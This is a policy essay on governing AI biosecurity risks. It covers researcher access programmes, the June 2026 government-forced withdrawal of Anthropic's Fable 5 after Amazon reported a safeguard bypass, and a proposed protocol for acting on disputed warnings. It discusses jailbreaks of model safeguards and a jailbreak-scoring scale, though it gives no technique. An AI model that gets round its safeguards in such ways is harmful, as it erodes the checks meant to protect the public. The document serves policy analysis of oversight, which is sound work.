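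OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, launched on 29 May, gives selected defenders free use of GPT-Rosalind. Bind (2026) reports that academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and mission-driven organisations worldwide can apply. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists intended uses, including disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and the development of vaccines and treatments. Applicants explain how their project would make society more resilient and what support they need. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also lists screening and says OpenAI will help launch the finished tools. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will access OpenAI's models through the programme.

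The OpenAI scheme suits a health ministry planning an outbreak-warning tool better than a virologist with a basic research question and no product in mind. She would do better to apply to Anthropic, or to OpenAI for general biology access, though she might have to pay. At both companies, staff who also want to sell the model decide who counts as a legitimate biologist. IBBIS at least lets applicants challenge a refusal. The two companies could let an outside scientist review disputed refusals, and publish how many applications they refuse and why.

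### Researchers whom the checks shut out

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions, particularly over those in poorer countries. A virologist at Oxford can satisfy most of these checks in an afternoon, while someone equally able at a new institute in Uganda may have a personal email address, few publications and no biosafety officer to sign a form. Several of their interviewees wanted more flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the decision, because an automated check would reject anyone it didn't recognise.

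Access to a model can depend as much on a laboratory's nationality as on its money. HLTH (2026) reported that after the export-control dispute in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of approved American organisations while it discussed wider access. A foreign laboratory that relied on the model could do nothing to regain access sooner, however good its credentials.

Full openness doesn't guarantee equal access either. A free download is of little use to a laboratory that lacks powerful computers or people who can run the software. Rosetta Commons, a community of protein designers, credits both open sharing and web servers that supply computing power with spreading these tools to many more scientists, in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2025). A free hosted tool with a light identity check could therefore reach more people in Kampala than an unrestricted download,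 if someone pays for the servers. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer that computing at little or no cost.

Hosts could also let a national health ministry, a regional disease-control agency or a scientist who already has access vouch for an applicant, and could accept a video call in place of a missing publication record. Personal references favour people with good connections, so they should be only one option among several. Publishing approval rates and waiting times by country would show whether the alternatives were working.

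Poorer countries also supply many of the samples this research depends on, and they might stop sending them, as in the H5N1 case. A laboratory in Indonesia, for example, might send samples abroad and then find the resulting data held at level 3, in a secure environment that its own scientists couldn't enter. A data board could prevent this by reserving places in that environment for scientists from the country that supplied the samples and paying for the computers and training they need to use it.

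## Acting on a disputed warning

A vetted scientist may discover that a company's model gives more dangerous help than the company believed. If the company disagrees with her and the model already has millions of users, it is too late to work out who decides. People need to know beforehand who may raise an alarm, how much evidence justifies acting on it, who can restrict or withdraw a model and how fast, and who reviews the decision afterwards. The US government and Anthropic had settled very little of this when a warning about Anthropic's newest models arrived in June 2026. The warning was about hacking, not biology, but it led to the first known case of the government forcing a frontier model off the market.

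### The shutdown, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. On Wednesday Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of such models, including for biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

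Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had meanwhile found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the workaround on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

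Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm. It barred foreign citizens anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

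Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday 16 June. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a group of trusted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again. Constantin noted that Fable was still offline then. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day.

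### What each side believed

The government thought the model behind both products was more dangerous than anything else on the market. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, the company refused, and export controls were a last resort.

Officials also had an older worry about who could use an earlier version of Mythos. After they approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that suspicions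 about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the June controls.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It later found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

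Anthropic has the stronger argument about the bypass, because a result that a small, older model can reproduce is poor evidence that Fable was uniquely dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's account, and the government does not appear to have published its own assessment. Improving Fable's filter also could not have settled the separate suspicion about China.

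Politics made the reasons for the controls harder to judge. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military use of its models, and the Defense Secretary celebrated the controls. However, DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

### The letter and its legal basis

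Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

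Lawyers disagree about whether export rules fit this case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face but points out that people who use Fable online never receive its weights. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to some remote access. An essay from the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models but not the controlled items they might help someone produce.

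Export controls might suit a biological case slightly better. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the 2018 export law lets the department require a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. But the doubts about remote use would remain, and a rule about foreign citizens would not stop an American attacker. The June directive stopped Americans too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign citizens.

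### What a shared procedure would have changed

Amazon's researchers could have sent their report to CAISI and Anthropic at the same time if there had been an agreed procedure. Kessler insists that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government assessed the risk itself, but Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by that evening. Anthropic had already compared Fable's results with those of other models, so CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison within a day and given both sides the same written findings.

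Officials would also have had a middle option between leaving Fable alone and shutting it down. Anthropic could have sent all security questions to an older model while it trained a better filter. That filter now blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Other customers could have kept using Fable, and cyber defenders need not have lost Mythos for two weeks. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, but a few days of rerouting would have given Anthropic time to test for that.

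A procedure could have required the government to state each concern separately, so that Anthropic knew whether a complaint was about a filter or a customer. It would not have repaired the distrust.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

The second dispute also concerns cyber security, but this time the companies reported their own discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

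The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed this account.

The government's public warnings were also confusing. On 2 December three agencies, including the NSA, said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

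Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026) after their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies say they told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, but neither announced a pause.

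The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause could deprive defenders of early warning without stopping a foreign attacker from finding the same weakness.

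This dispute went better than the one in June. The companies came forward, officials had months to prepare, and no customer lost a product. But outsiders can't tell exactly what the government asked for, on what authority or for how long. VandeHei calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking", but also likens the NSA's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It is easy to defend keeping a mathematical method secret, but the government could still publish who may request a pause, how long a pause lasts and who can end it.

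### What would differ in biology

Goldwasser's argument is weaker for biology because defenders, unlike those in encryption, seldom have a replacement ready. Pausing a narrow line of dangerous research is therefore easier to justify if work on detection and treatment continues. Her point about other laboratories still applies, since a foreign team may make the same discovery during the pause.

Officials would also have weaker evidence, because testers could not lawfully try out models' answers about a virus. They could still compare several models' answers as quickly as Anthropic compared answers about software. Hersman expects "a complex window of ambiguity" in which people are anxious and share little context.

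Those responding to a disputed biological warning would usually have more time than those responding to a cyber warning. A hacker may be able to use a working attack the same night, while a biological attacker probably still faces weeks or months of laboratory work, so a 90-minute deadline would seldom make sense. Withdrawing the model would not take back advice that users had already received, so the company should search its logs as soon as it confirms the problem.

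Biology also offers more places to intervene. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures from a RAND report, including controlling materials, watching for misuse and using public health preparedness as a deterrent. A company can block biology questions and leave the rest of its model running. But Lawfare warns that policymakers might be unable to fix the problem once a developer releases a model openly.

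### Agreeing the triggers

In 2023 Panjabi, then a White House biosecurity official, learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed to use sustained spread between people as the trigger. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

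In October 2026 Panjabi proposed three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action. Most of these actions are policies that would take months to put in place, so the last column of this table adds something officials could do the same day.

| Panjabi's trigger | His paired action | A possible same-day step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent testing of models before release | Send biology questions to an older model while testers check |
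| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools | Hold the order and verify the customer |
| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers | Warn suppliers and other developers |

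Earlier that week, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. This voluntary agreement calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Panjabi objects that it still largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how little effort an attack would then need, and how easily other people could find the technique. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first two measures. A biological version should also record whether anyone has already used the jailbreak. CAISI should decide which scores trigger action, because officials would use the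 scale to judge the companies that wrote it.

According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Seven days is reasonable for a full report, but developers should give a first warning by phone before then.

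### A biological alarm, hour by hour

Suppose a university virologist finds that a model released this week gives unusually good advice about growing a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards on. The developer has agreed with CAISI in advance on three levels of response:

- **Level 1** sends questions about that group of viruses to an older model for 72 hours. CAISI's duty officer can order it on one credible report.
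- **Level 2** does the same for all biology questions, for up to 14 days. It requires two of three vetted virologists to agree that the advice goes well beyond what older models give.
- **Level 3** withdraws the model. The Commerce Secretary must approve it in writing, on evidence that someone is misusing the model or that narrower measures have failed.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 9 am) | The virologist sends CAISI and the company a short warning that leaves out the advice itself. |
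| 1 | The company reproduces the result and preserves its logs. CAISI orders level 1. |
| 3 | Testers put the same questions to four other models. Three vetted virologists start reading the answers in a secure room, without knowing which model wrote them. |
| 8 | Two of them think the new model would save a trained person several weeks. The third thinks a textbook would do as well. CAISI moves to level 2. |
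| 10 | The company finds nine other accounts that asked similar questions. Seven belong to its own testers and one to a vaccine firm. It describes the ninth to the FBI without naming the user. |
| 12 | CAISI gives the company written reasons and a list of what to fix. Other developers learn only which ability to test for. |
| 36 | The company delivers a new filter. |
| 48 | The filter stops 196 of 200 attempts, and the virologists find nothing useful in the other four answers. CAISI ends level 2. |
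| 73 (Monday, 10 am) | Level 1 expires because nobody has asked to renew it. |

The model stays available, and most customers notice no change. If the third virologist was right, vaccine laboratories lost the best answers about that group of viruses for three days and about the rest of biology for less than two days, so the mistake did fairly little harm. The ninth account is a harder problem, because a description may not be enough to get a warrant.

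The company can appeal to a named official outside CAISI, who must answer within a day, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal. A panel that played no part in the decision reads the file within 30 days and publishes a summary. The panel checks both whether the evidence met the agreed standard and whether the warning turned out to be true, because officials can make a sensible decision about a warning that later proves false.

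### Practising before a crisis

Hersman proposes tabletop exercises for both routine sharing and a crisis, in which officials and company staff talk through an invented situation. University virologists and DNA suppliers should take part too. One exercise could involve a false alarm, and another could begin on a public holiday with the decision-maker on a plane. The organisers should time how long the answers take to reach a qualified reader, because gaps in a contact list may not show until someone tries to use it.

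An exercise helps only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, a large exercise simulating a flu pandemic, and its draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge. Federal agencies had similar trouble when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. After each exercise, the participants should assign someone to fix each problem by a set date, then run that part of the exercise again.

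### When reporting brings punishment

Companies could reasonably conclude from the events of June that they, or a business partner, can lose a product if they give a warning. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

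Pressure does get companies to share some information. AEI quotes Lutnick as saying Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of malicious activity and to work with it on future model releases. Anthropic also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to share its threat reports before publishing them. The companies' candour about encryption suggests the June shutdown did not stop them talking to the government. But encryption findings affect the companies' own security, and they had reason to expect others would make the same discoveries.

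A company has more reason to keep quiet about a flaw that only its own staff know about. Suppose it thinks that reporting the flaw carries a 20 per cent chance of a long shutdown, and that the chance rises to 60 per cent if an outsider reports it first. If the company cares only about avoiding a shutdown, silence is the better choice whenever it thinks an outsider has less than a one in three chance of finding the flaw (0.20 ÷ 0.60). If officials cut the chance of a shutdown to 5 per cent for companies that report promptly, silence would be better only when the outsider's chance of finding the flaw was below one in 12.

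Officials can reduce the risk by starting with the narrowest restriction that would work and making clear that it is not a finding of fault. They can save fines and longer shutdowns for companies that knowingly hide a danger or refuse to fix it. They should still be able to withdraw a model whose developer promptly reported the problem, because the public may be in just as much danger. In that case, they should give their reasons in writing, set a date for review and let the company release the model again as soon as it passes an agreed test.
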